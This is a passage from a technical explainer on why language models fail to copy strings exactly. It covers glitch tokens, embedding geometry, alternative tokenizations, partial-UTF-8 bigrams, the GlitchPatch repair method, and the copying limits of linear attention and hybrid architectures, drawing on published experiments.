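To repeat *X*, the circuit produces *h* = (0.25, 0.2). The logits are now 0.5, 0.4 and −0.45, which give probabilities of about 0.44 for *cat*, 0.39 for *dog* and 0.17 for *X*. Under greedy decoding the model writes "cat", although "dog" is almost as probable.

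Now suppose that *X* has a good input vector, (1, 1), but the same output vector as before. The circuit produces *h* = (5, 5), which is strong and clearly different from the vectors for *cat* and *dog*, so later layers could use it to answer questions about *X*. But the logits for *cat*, *dog* and *X* are 10, 10 and −10, so the probability of writing *X* is about one in a billion.

The next table changes the two vectors of *X* separately. A suitable output vector here is (1.5, 1.5).

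| Input vector of *X* | Output vector of *X* | Logits (*cat*, *dog*, *X*) | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 0.5, 0.4, −0.45 | "cat", narrowly |
| Good | Poor | 10, 10, −10 | "cat" or "dog" |
| Poor | Good | 0.5, 0.4, 0.675 | "X", narrowly |
| Good | Good | 10, 10, 15 | "X" |

In the third row, the model copies *X* correctly but assigns it a probability of only 38%. A real vocabulary has many thousands of competing tokens, and one of them would probably score higher.

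Unlike the example, real models rescale the vector at each position before most calculations, so a short input vector doesn't have to produce a weak signal. But if the vector's direction is random, rescaling amplifies the vector without correcting its direction. The model may then assign high probability to a wrong reply, and narrow margins like those in the first row may be less common in practice than the example implies.

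### From a poor vector to a strange reply

**Substitution.** When the source gives the copying circuit little information, the rest of the prompt can determine the answer. A few informal trials with ChatGPT in early 2023 fit this explanation well. Asked to repeat "2+5=ertodd" exactly, it replied "2+5=7", and it gave the same answer when a blank replaced the token. Asked to repeat a line about "a Mechdragon from New Orleans", it wrote about "a person from New Orleans". It dropped another anomalous token, 龍契士, from the sentence. In each case ChatGPT seems to have treated the token as a blank, which it either filled in or left out.

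This doesn't explain why ChatGPT returned " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". The reply was consistent, so the token's input vector may have pointed towards words with that meaning by chance. A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins' follow-up post asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with the token and got "disperse", "allocate" and "circulate", among others. The two models' similar answers support the idea that the token had a stable but wrong meaning in this family of models, but no one outside OpenAI could inspect the vectors to confirm it.

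The same test suggests that models could read some tokens they couldn't repeat. For " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, text-davinci-003 listed "cryptocurrency", "blockchain" and "Bitcoin". The token's input vector must have contained some correct information, as in the second row of the table. But the test had no controls, and the model also gave fluent associations for meaningless strings, so only associations that someone can check, such as those for " gmaxwell", count as evidence.

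Davinci-instruct-beta often returned the fragment " newcom" whatever token it was asked to repeat, which needs another explanation. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that " newcom" had a privileged position among GPT-3's vectors. They couldn't test this, and GPT-2 and GPT-J didn't show the same pattern.

**Unstable answers.** The wording of a request also affects *h*. Suppose one wording adds (0, 0.1) to it. When the model repeats *cat*, the logits of *cat* and *dog* are then 10 and 0.2, so the reply is still "cat". When it repeats the original *X*, they are 0.5 and 0.6, and the reply changes from "cat" to "dog". Davinci-instruct-beta's different answers to different wordings fit this pattern. If rounding errors cause the different answers to *identical* prompts, the top logits must be much closer together, like those of *cat* and *dog* in the second row. Both explanations are plausible, but Rumbelow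 and Watkins reported no token probabilities that would confirm them.

**Early stopping.** Suppose the vocabulary also has an end-of-text token with a logit of 1. The model still copies *cat*, which has a logit of 10. But when the token to copy is *X*, the end-of-text token has the highest logit, so the reply ends at once. This may be why ChatGPT often stopped after an opening quotation mark, but that is also conjecture.

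Experiments have tested the general copying mechanism better than they have tested why particular tokens fail. Researchers have shown that copying heads pass on what they find at the position they copy from, and that a model can lose the ability to copy text exactly but still keep its meaning. To test the explanation for a particular glitch token, they could replace only its input vector with that of an ordinary token and see how the reply changes, then do the same with only its output vector.

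### Does closeness to the average cause failure?

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) proposed a simpler hypothesis, that tokens are harder to repeat when their vectors are close to the average of all token vectors. The table shows the distances from that average on which they based it.

| Model | Input and output vectors | Typical distance from the average | Distance of an anomalous token |
|---|---|---|---|
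| GPT2-small | Tied | 3.39 | 1.54 (" TheNitrome") |
| GPT2-xl | Tied | 1.84 | 3.32 (" TheNitrome") |
| GPT-J | Separate | 1.00 | 0.06 (" SolidGoldMagikarp") |

The token " TheNitrome" is among the closest to the average in GPT2-small but among the farthest in GPT2-xl. The closest tokens in GPT2-xl are very common ones, such as " It" and " That", which the model can presumably repeat. So closeness to the average can't be a general cause of failure. It could still make repetition harder in some models, since GPT2-xl repeated more of the anomalous tokens than the other two. To test this properly, researchers would have to check whether tokens closer to the average fail more often within a single model.

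Other readers replied that the hypothesis confuses input vectors with output vectors. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for both, so training moves even the vectors of unused tokens. GPT-J has separate input vectors, which the distances in the table are based on, and training can only shrink the input vector of an unused token. Being close to the average therefore means different things in GPT2-small and GPT-J.

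An input vector can explain why GPT-J can't read a token, but the model also needs a good output vector to write it, and the input-vector distances don't show whether it has one. One reader suspected that GPT-J has more trouble repeating rare tokens because it uses separate matrices for input and output. GPT2-small uses the same matrix for both and did about equally badly, so the results don't settle this.

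The objection doesn't explain why the two GPT-2 models show opposite patterns, since both have tied embeddings. But the distances suggest that the unused tokens moved together. In GPT2-small, the 20 or so tokens closest to the average include many unused control characters, and all lie between 1.53 and 1.54 from it. The farthest 20 are much more spread out, from 4.99 to 5.57. If the unused tokens form a tight group, its distance from the average may depend on where the other tokens ended up, which can vary between models.

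The tokens' closeness to the average also helps explain how they were found. In spaces with many dimensions, points near the average tend to be among the nearest neighbours of many other points, an effect known as hubness. Rumbelow and Watkins were looking for the token nearest to the centre of each group, so they were likely to find the same few repeatedly. This effect depends only on distances, so it would occur even if the models could repeat every one of these tokens.

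### What happens inside Llama 2

The vectors at the network's input and output can't show what happens between them. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) recorded the internal values of Llama-2-7b-chat while it processed repetition prompts. They first asked the model to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens at temperature 0, and it failed on 6,425 (20%). They then compared these tokens with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens that it had repeated correctly.

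Normal and glitch tokens produced different attention weights and MLP values. The attention weights for normal tokens mostly fell in a low range with a smooth distribution, while those for glitch tokens were more irregular. In a two-dimensional projection of the MLP values, normal tokens formed a dense cluster and glitch tokens were widely scattered.

Zhang and colleagues compared layers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to shift to turn it into the other. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31 of the 32-layer network. They conclude that a small disturbance in the early layers grows as it passes through the model.

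Attention weights also differed between normal and glitch tokens in Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In Qwen, the weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral, typical values were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens. All three models show a gap, but its size and shape vary, so no single attention weight identifies a glitch token in every model.

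These differences can be used to predict many failures. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal values from a tenth of each vocabulary and applied it to the rest. Across five models, it found 64% of the glitch tokens. The method reports a suspect token only if the model fails to repeat it in a test, so every reported token was guaranteed to be a real failure.

It is less clear that the unusual values cause the failures. The researchers chose the normal tokens at random and didn't match them by language, length or type. If glitch tokens are more often symbols or fragments of foreign words, this may explain some of the differences. A model also prepares its next word in the late layers, so large differences there may partly reflect a reply that has already gone wrong. Changing the MLP values allowed the models to repeat about half of the glitch tokens, which is better evidence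 that the values matter.

Under-trained tokens don't explain most of the 20% failure rate. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 32 in the largest Llama 2 model. Even if their strict test missed many, the model probably learned most of the 6,425 failing tokens reasonably well but doesn't copy them exactly when they appear alone.

### Tokens that can never be chosen

A token's output vector can, in theory, make it impossible to write under greedy decoding. Suppose that the toy vocabulary has a fourth token, *fish*, with the output vector (−3, −3). The output vector of *X*, (−1, −1), is then a weighted average of the other three:

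*u*(*X*) = ¼ *u*(*cat*) + ¼ *u*(*dog*) + ½ *u*(*fish*)

Each logit is the dot product of an output vector with *h*, so the logits follow the same rule:

*z*(*X*) = ¼ *z*(*cat*) + ¼ *z*(*dog*) + ½ *z*(*fish*)

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so whatever *h* the network produces, at least one other token scores at least as high as *X*. The model could still write *X* if it sampled tokens at random, but greedy decoding could choose it only in an exact tie.

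Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call such tokens "unargmaxable" in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. These tokens can exist only when the vocabulary has more tokens than each vector has numbers, as in nearly all language models.

The researchers check a token by looking for an *h* that gives it the highest logit. They first try the token's output vector as *h*, since a dot product tends to be large when two vectors point the same way. If another token gets a higher logit, they reflect *h* across the boundary where the two tokens' logits are equal and try again. If 2,500 attempts fail, they switch to a slower method that either finds a suitable *h* or proves that none exists within a realistic range.

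"Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice" reports no unargmaxable tokens, which are tokens a model can never rank as most likely, in any of the seven language models tested, including GPT-2 and BERT. Of 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, all from one group of 32 models published by the University of Helsinki's language technology team. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled text, and only two were stems of real words. One was "erecti", which the tokenizer produced only for misspellings and rare medical terms. The translation models had other ways to write the same text, so the effect on translations was probably small.

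The problem is rare because the vectors have so many dimensions. For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens with random output vectors, Grivas and colleagues would expect no unargmaxable tokens once the vectors have more than about 30 dimensions. Trained vectors aren't random, and the 2022 study doesn't cover today's models with larger vocabularies. But those models' vectors also have more dimensions, which makes the problem less likely.

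GPT-2's vocabulary includes " SolidGoldMagikarp" and the other anomalous tokens from 2023, and every one of them passed. The output vectors therefore allow GPT-2 to repeat each of these tokens, and when it fails, it is because the network doesn't produce a suitable *h*. The original toy example, without *fish*, has the same problem. *X* would have the highest logit if *h* were (−1, −1), but the copying circuit only multiplies the input vector by 5, so an input vector of (0.05, 0.04) or (1, 1) can't produce negative numbers.

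## The same string split into different tokens

A language model receives token IDs, not letters, so its ability to repeat a string can depend on how the tokenizer splits it. Capitalizing a letter or adding a space or quotation mark can change the split. In the toy vocabulary, *newest* is a single token. If the vocabulary also had a capital *N*, *Newest* would be four tokens (*N*, *e*, *w* and *est·*), because the merges that build *new* start from a lowercase *n*. If the old split contains a glitch token and the new one doesn't, the model may be able to repeat text it failed on before.

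### Spaces and quotation marks

In early 2023 one user found that GPT-3 handled "ForgeModLoader" normally without quotation marks, but behaved abnormally when the string was in single or double quotation marks. The user didn't report how the string was tokenized in each case. The difference probably arises because the vocabulary has a token for the string without a leading space. The tokenizer can use that token when the string follows a quotation mark, but has to split the string differently when it follows a space.

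Another informal experiment from the same time is more convincing. The tester asked ChatGPT to repeat 16 made-up words ending in "ertodd", an anomalous token, and listed the tokens for nine of them. The table shows six of the nine, each with a space in front.

| String | Tokens | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| ertodd | space, *ertodd* | nothing |
| tertodd | *t*, *ertodd* | t |
| qwertyertodd | *q*, *wer*, *ty*, *ertodd* | qwerty |
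| etertodd | *e*, *ter*, *t*, *odd* | etertodd |
| repeatertodd | *repe*, *ater*, *t*, *odd* | repeatertodd |
| four-seatertodd | *four*, *-*, *se*, *ater*, *t*, *odd* | four-seatertodd |

Of the nine strings, ChatGPT copied the three that consist of ordinary tokens. For each of the other six, it returned the text before the anomalous token and then stopped. It could therefore write the letters "ertodd" when they were split into ordinary tokens, but not when they reached it as a single token.

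Newer models have the same problem. Tang and colleagues compare "fortawesome", a glitch token, with "fort awesome", which consists of normal tokens. The model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

### Changing the tokens but not the text

Adding a space changes the string as well as the split, so it can't show for certain which of the two mattered. A cleaner test keeps the text the same and gives the model different token IDs. An alternative tokenization is any sequence of tokens, other than the canonical one, that decodes to the same string. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the set of all valid tokenizations of a string *x* as:

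𝒯(*x*) = {*t* ∈ *V*\* : decode(*t*) = *x*}

Here *V*\* is the set of all finite sequences of tokens from the vocabulary *V*. One member of 𝒯(*x*) is the canonical tokenization, and the others are alternatives. The toy word *lowest* has twelve valid tokenizations, eleven of which are alternatives. The number of valid tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

To pick a tokenization at random, with each equally likely, a program has to count the ways to finish the string after each possible first token. *Newest* can start with *newest·*, which completes it, or with *new*, *ne* or *n*, each of which leaves four ways to finish. That makes 13 tokenizations, so the program should choose *newest·* with probability 1/13 and each of the others with probability 4/13. It then does the same for the next token.

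*Broken Tokens?* reports that models usually handle non-canonical tokenizations well, even though they see almost none in training. The researchers tested three models on 20 English benchmarks, with the text split either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
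| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

In another test, which is close to a repetition test, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words split into tokens in unusual ways. It got 90.8% right before instruction training and 92.0% after. However, the prompt also told the model to correct any typos, so the test measures whether the model recognises a word, not whether it copies it exactly.

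The permission to correct typos matters because the model seems to mistake unusual splits for misspellings. When choosing between a real misspelling and a correct word with an unusual split, it identified the misspelling 55.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Before instruction training, it scored 48.2%. At that stage, models given text split into single characters also wrote misspelled replies, such as "Yoou" and "haviin". In a strict repetition test, a model might add misspellings to a correct string or correct misspellings it should have copied.

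After instruction training, the models usually replied in canonical tokens even when the prompt was split unusually. But a model occasionally writes other tokens. It might write *no* and *body*, for example, when the tokenizer would use a single token for "nobody". Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, sampled texts from Llama-2-7b and compared its tokens with the ones the tokenizer would have chosen. About 0.2% of the tokens differed, but 17.7% of the 100-token texts had at least one difference.

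The canonical split isn't always the best one for the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct counted letters correctly 73.5% of the time when words were split into single characters, compared with 66.5% with the canonical split. Its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right instead of from the left.

### Differences between languages

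English may be unusually easy because tokenizers and training data contain so much of it. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Splitting the text randomly lowered the average score by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Splitting it into single characters lowered the score by 41%, 16% and 21%, respectively. Scores tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

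The position of token boundaries seems to affect accuracy, at least outside English, even when the number of tokens barely changes. Alternative splits usually contain more tokens, which could itself lower accuracy, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task with splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell in 23 of 24 languages, though usually by less than five points. In Hungarian it fell from 78.9% to 71.1%, but in English only from 88.0% to 87.9%.

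Some texts can be split into tokens in only a few ways. Qwen3's tokenizer splits Bengali almost into single characters, which leaves a few thousand valid tokenizations for a typical test sentence. Gemma 3's tokenizer has longer Bengali tokens and allows about 10⁶⁴. Many Armenian sentences have exactly one valid tokenization in Qwen3, so if one of them contains a token that the model can't handle, there is no other split to use.

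None of these benchmarks requires an exact copy. A model can misread a word and still choose the right answer, so the figures probably overstate how accurately models would repeat text with unusual splits.

### Pairs of partial characters

A repetition can also fail when each token seems well trained but the combination is new to the model. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, built such combinations from partial UTF-8 tokens, which hold only some of a character's bytes. The phrase "ट能" is an example. It consists of a letter from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and a Chinese character. The method has four steps:

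1. Find a token that ends with an incomplete character. The token E0 A4 needs one more byte.
2. Find a token that starts with the right number of spare bytes. The token 9F E8 83 BD has one spare byte, 9F, followed by the three bytes of 能.
3. Join the two tokens, decode them to text and encode that text again. Keep the pair only if the tokenizer returns the same two tokens.
4. Keep only phrases that mix scripts, because the model has probably never seen those two tokens together.

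To exclude under-trained tokens, the researchers ranked the tokens in each vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's indicators and used only the better-trained half. For each phrase, they also built a comparison phrase from complete tokens that ranked slightly lower, meaning they were slightly less trained.

The researchers gave each model four chances to reproduce a phrase. They asked it to repeat the phrase exactly, asked about the phrase's meaning in two other prompts, and asked for the output of a short Python program that printed the phrase as a username. They counted a phrase as a failure only if the model got it wrong all four times. They then repeated the test with the same phrases split at the boundaries between characters, so that "ट能" became ट and 能.

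| Model | Failures with partial tokens | Failures with complete tokens (comparison phrases) | Failures with partial-token phrases split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

(Mistral-Nemo had 71 phrases and the other models 100.)

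The last column is the strongest evidence that the tokens cause the failures. Its text is identical to that in the first column, but splitting it differently cut failures by 90% in Llama 3.1 and by 98% in Mistral-Nemo. The new split should, if anything, be harder to copy, because it has more tokens to get right and the tokenizer would never produce it, so the model can't have seen it in training.

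Under-training of single tokens can't easily explain this, since the comparison tokens had slightly less training and still rarely failed. Jang and colleagues suggest that partial tokens depend too much on their neighbours. The token E0 A4 can begin many Devanagari letters, so it has little meaning until the next token completes the letter. The model learns to interpret it next to its usual neighbours, which don't include a token that ends in a Chinese character, so in a sense the pair is under-trained even though neither token is.

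The copying heads can copy random tokens without using their meaning, so it's still unclear why they don't solve the problem. After writing E0 A4, the model may give the usual continuations such high logits that the copying heads can't outweigh them. Jang and colleagues didn't measure the logits, so this is conjecture.

In one example, Qwen2.5 replied to "ट能" with a replacement symbol and "능", which is how Korean writes the sound of 能. It seems to have recognised the Chinese character but written it in the wrong script, much like GPT-5's reply to the Abkhaz word.

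Two models don't fit the general pattern well. Command R did slightly worse with the new split. The researchers mention that its vocabulary is about twice as large as the others', but they have no firm explanation. Exaone still failed on half the phrases and also on a fifth of the comparison phrases, so it may have trouble with unusual text however the tokenizer splits it. The researchers chose phrases that were likely to fail, so these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

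### Repairing glitch tokens by splitting them

If a model can process a string when it is split into smaller tokens, developers could fix a glitch token without changing the model. The obvious way is to delete the merge rule that builds the token, which Tang and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters.

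Deleting the rules fixed 36.8% of Llama's glitch tokens and 40.7% of Qwen's, but it also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of their normal tokens. Because normal tokens are much more common, both models ended up with more failures than before. In Llama, the change fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. Normal tokens broke because BPE builds long tokens from shorter ones. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, but BPE also uses it to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule that forms "rastructure", "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens, and the model fails on it.

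Undoing merges one step further raised Qwen's fix rate to 44.2% but lowered Llama's to 33.1%, and it did more damage to normal tokens in both models.

Tang and colleagues instead propose GlitchPatch, which leaves the tokenizer unchanged. After the tokenizer produces its IDs, a small program replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that has the same bytes. "Infrastructure" keeps its single token because the program's table includes the ID for "rastructure" but not the ID for "Infrastructure".

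To find candidates for the table, the method looks for ways to cover a glitch token's bytes with normal tokens. It searches the whole vocabulary, not just the pieces that BPE merged to make the token. When the researchers allowed only those pieces, the fix rate for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5% to 73.8%.

There are often too many candidates to test in full, so the method first gives each candidate *p* a rough score, where lower is better:

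*J*(*p*) = Σ *f*(*v*) + 0.5 × Σ *f*(*u*, *v*) + 0.02 × Δ

Here *f*(*v*) is the share of three short tests that the model fails with piece *v*, and *f*(*u*, *v*) is the same share for two neighbouring pieces. Δ is the number of tokens that the replacement adds, which can't exceed eight. The score includes pairs because two good tokens can make a bad combination, as Jang and colleagues found. Leaving out the pairs lowered Qwen's fix rate to 81.7%.

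**Testing them.** The eight candidates with the lowest scores then go through fuller tests. Each must pass one repetition, one spelling and one counting prompt. Twelve further prompts determine its utility:

*U* = *N*(fixed) / 12 − 2 × *N*(broken) / *m* − 0.02 × Δ / 8

*N*(fixed) is the number of prompts the model failed with the original token and now passes, and *N*(broken) is the number it used to pass and now fails. *m* is the number it passed originally. Suppose the model passed six of the twelve prompts with the original token. A replacement that adds two tokens, fixes five of the failures and breaks nothing has a utility of 0.41. If it also breaks one prompt, its utility drops to 0.08, just above the minimum of 0.05. The winning candidate has to pass four more prompts before it enters the table.

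GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.1% of the glitch tokens across ten models, ranging from 80.5% for Gemma-4-E4B to 91.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. The average was 82.2% for tokens that originally failed the repetition task. The repetition figure is more relevant here, because giving the model a token in pieces should itself make the token easier to spell and its letters easier to count.

No normal token stopped working, because GlitchPatch by design never replaces one. But replacing a glitch token can still make a right answer wrong. Across ten models and four general benchmarks, GlitchPatch replaced a token in 489 cases. Five answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

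The researchers also put 2,000 random glitch tokens from each of five models into sentences of 15 to 25 tokens and asked the models to copy the sentences. The scoring ignored differences in spacing but otherwise required an exact match. Replacing the glitch tokens raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 65.7%. About a third of the copies still failed, partly because some tokens had no replacement. Some sentences may also have been hard to copy for other reasons, but the experiment did not include matching sentences without glitch tokens to measure how often this happened.

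In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no other usable split, mostly because they were single bytes or very short units, so they couldn't be repaired this way. The fix rate was 85.4% for tokens with one to three alternative splits and 98.7% for those with more than 50.

### Repairs inside the model

Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with three methods that change the model or its calculations. Zhang and colleagues' GlitchProber corrects unusual MLP values while the model runs. GlitchEdit mixes the glitch token's vector with those of similar normal tokens. GlitchCleaner trains a small extra module that switches on when a glitch token appears. The table gives fix rates and counts of broken tokens for all ten models, and its last column gives sentence-copying results for five.

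| Method | What it changes | Average fix rate | Normal tokens broken (total) | Sentences copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | | | 39.5% |
| GlitchProber | Values inside the network | 24.6% | 382 | 41.3% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's vector | 58.4% | 182 | 47.0% |
| GlitchCleaner | An added module | 70.7% | 713 | 53.8% |
| GlitchPatch | Token IDs in the prompt | 85.1% | 0 | 65.7% |

All four methods break very few of the roughly 1.6 million normal tokens. GlitchPatch's main practical advantage is that developers can use it without changing the model's weights or code. However, each table works for only one version of a model, so developers must build a new one after any further training. Building a table took between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight A100 processors.

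### What a successful repair proves

If a model fails to repeat a string but succeeds when only the token IDs change, the text itself didn't cause the failure. This rules out a word filter and makes a trained refusal unlikely.

If splitting a token lets the model repeat the string, the original token may still have had a good input vector, because splitting changes both what the model reads and what it can copy. Suppose that *X*, the under-trained token in the earlier toy example, stands for the text "cow" and has a good input vector but a poor output vector. The model can read *X* but can't write it. If the prompt contains *c* and *ow* instead, the model can repeat "cow" by copying those two tokens, without having to write *X*.

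Tasks that don't require the model to write the token are better evidence about input vectors. Tang and colleagues measured how well models predicted the 32 tokens that followed a glitch token in a passage. GlitchPatch didn't change those 32 tokens, but the average prediction error was 3.8% lower with it. The models also gave more relevant answers about things whose names contained a glitch token, with accuracy rising from 43.7% to 69.3%. Both results suggest that the models had trouble reading many of the original tokens.

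GlitchEdit provides more direct evidence because it changes only the token's input vector in a model with separate input and output matrices. Llama-3.1-8B keeps these matrices separate, and GlitchEdit fixed 59.2% of its glitch tokens. A better input vector was therefore enough to fix many tokens, although the 59.2% also includes the spelling and counting tasks.

Researchers could test whether output vectors are also at fault by recording which tokens a model writes when a repaired copy succeeds. If it writes the original glitch token, that token's output vector works well enough and the problem was in reading the token. If it writes the smaller pieces, the output vector may still be bad. The models in *Broken Tokens?* usually wrote canonical tokens, but their prompts were mostly ordinary text. Tang and colleagues don't report which tokens their models wrote.

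A poor input vector also can't be the whole explanation. If it were, almost any split into familiar pieces should work, but splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes fixed only 48–54% of them in three models, even with no limit on length. This fits the evidence that models can mistake an unusual split for a misspelling, and that some combinations of tokens cause trouble even if each token is fine alone.

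A successful repair also doesn't show that the original token was under-trained. The token may be well trained but appear so often inside a longer word that the model completes the word, as ChatGPT did when it turned "ignty" into "sovereignty". Splitting the string differently might prevent this, but nobody seems to have tested how many of the repairs work that way.

The exact success rates are less certain than the basic finding. GlitchPatch comes from an October 2026 preprint, and no other team has replicated it. The method chooses replacements using repetition, spelling and counting prompts, and the main evaluation uses the same three tasks with different wording, so the 85.1% measures how well the replacements do on the kind of test used to select them. Choosing the best of several candidates also raises the fix rate. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 71.8% with one candidate per token and 87.5%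 with eight.

The comparison with other methods also needs caution, because Tang and colleagues ran all of them. In their tests, GlitchProber fixed about a quarter of the glitch tokens, while Zhang and colleagues had reported about half in tests on different models. The claim that splitting a string differently can restore repetition has better support than any of these rates, because Jang and colleagues found the same effect in four of five models, using a different set of tokens.

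## Long, repetitive and misspelled strings

A model can miscopy a string even if all its tokens are well trained and the tokenizer splits it in the usual way. The string may be too long for the model's memory, or so repetitive that the model loses track of how far it has copied. If the string contains a typing error, the model may correct the error instead of copying it.

### Length and memory

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every token it has processed. *Priming* (2026), a paper on hybrid models, notes that this KV cache keeps each pair verbatim and grows with the text. The model can therefore look back at any token of the source, but each new token takes more memory and computation as the text gets longer.

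Linear attention models and state space models, such as Mamba, avoid this cost by keeping a state of fixed size. In the simplest kind of linear attention, the state *S* is a grid of numbers. For each token, the model multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value and adds the results to the grid:

*S*(*t*) = *S*(*t* − 1) + *k*(*t*) *v*(*t*)ᵀ

When it reads the grid with a query *q*, it gets a sum over everything it has stored:

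output = Σ (*q* · *k*(*i*)) *v*(*i*)

Suppose the model has stored three tokens with the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The query (1, 0) matches the first key exactly, but the output is the first value plus 0.7 times the third. Multiplying the query by ten makes the output ten times larger but leaves the proportions the same. Ordinary attention can separate the first and third tokens because the softmax exaggerates differences. If we leave out the division by √*d*, the query (10, 0) gives the first token 95% of the weight and the third about 5%.

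The fixed size also sets a hard limit. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved it with a counting argument much like the one for tokenizers that give several strings the same IDs. A state of *b* bits can take 2^*b* different values, and a vocabulary of *D* tokens allows *D*^*L* strings of length *L*. The model has only its state to copy from, so under greedy decoding each state leads to one reply. If all strings are equally likely, then:

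*P*(correct copy) ≤ 2^*b* / *D*^*L*

A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can hold 2,050 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The chance of correctly copying a random string ten tokens longer than that is below one in 10⁴⁶.

In practice, fixed-state models failed long before they reached this limit. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of attention models trained on the same text. They gave each model a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to complete a third copy. The smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) did far better than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion), although the large Mamba models had enough bits in their state to hold the passage. When the researchers shuffled the words, which makes text harder to compress, even the largest Mamba copied no 300-token passage correctly.

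In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) tested whether the training caused the failure. They trained an attention model and a linear attention model called DeltaNet, each with about 340 million parameters, on the same text. They measured how often each model correctly predicted the next token of a copy, before and after extra training on copying.

| Training | Source length | Attention | DeltaNet |
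|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 2,048 tokens | 95.4% | 56% |
| Ordinary text | 4,096 tokens | 33% | about 50% |
| Plus copying | 4,096 tokens | 100% | 99.8% |

Even without the source, DeltaNet predicted about half the tokens from the preceding words of the passage, so access to the source barely improved its predictions at 4,096 tokens. The attention model dropped to 33% because the source and copy together were twice as long as the texts it had trained on.

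After the extra training, DeltaNet copied almost every token without a larger state, so memory size had not been the main obstacle. Ordinary text gives a model little practice in exact recall. In the researchers' sample, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same context.

The 99.8% is less impressive as a test of repetition than it looks, because the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step, so one mistake couldn't affect the rest. It also leaves about eight wrong tokens in a copy of 4,096, and a single one is enough to fail. The extra training also damaged the model's general ability, cutting its accuracy on passages it hadn't seen before from 49.4% to 22.4%. Lindqvist and Orvieto had more success with a milder method, which repeated some sentences in the ordinary training text and gave more weight to tokens that depend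 on distant context. This improved recall but slightly worsened general language modelling.

Attention models also have a length limit, but it depends on training, not on state size. On strings longer than those used in the copying practice, the attention model fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens. DeltaNet declined more gradually, to 62% at 16,384.

### Hybrid models

Many recent open-weight models combine the two designs. According to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three linear attention layers for every ordinary attention layer, while Falcon-H1 runs attention and a state space model side by side in each block. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites evidence from 2024 that even a small share of attention layers closes much of the gap on tasks that require recall.

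The attention layers seem to do the looking up. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* reports an experiment in which a hybrid read a text, and its KV cache and fixed-size state were both saved. The model then answered a question with only one of the two, while the other was reset. The paper concludes that the model can't use the fixed-size state to look up particular items.

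The state may still help attention find the right place. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a two-layer hybrid can solve selective copying, a task in which a number in the text sets how many positions back the model must look. The Mamba layer stores the latest number, and the attention layer uses it to copy the token from that position. The proof assumes ideal weights, so it doesn't show that trained hybrids have learned to do this.

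Developers could also enlarge the state instead of adding attention layers, but the evidence is mixed. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy, the number of tokens copied correctly grew in proportion to the size of the state, at about one token for every 30 numbers in it. But *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger states brought diminishing returns. The two results may be compatible, because ordinary language models are trained much less on copying than those single layers were.

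We don't know how long a string current hybrids can copy exactly. A good test would compare a hybrid with an attention-only model of the same size and training, let each write the whole copy by itself, and count only perfect copies. No public study seems to have done this for large models. Guo and colleagues got an empty reply from Qwen3.5, a hybrid, but this is poor evidence of a memory limit because the string was one repeated character, which takes very little memory to store.

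### Losing the place in a run of identical words

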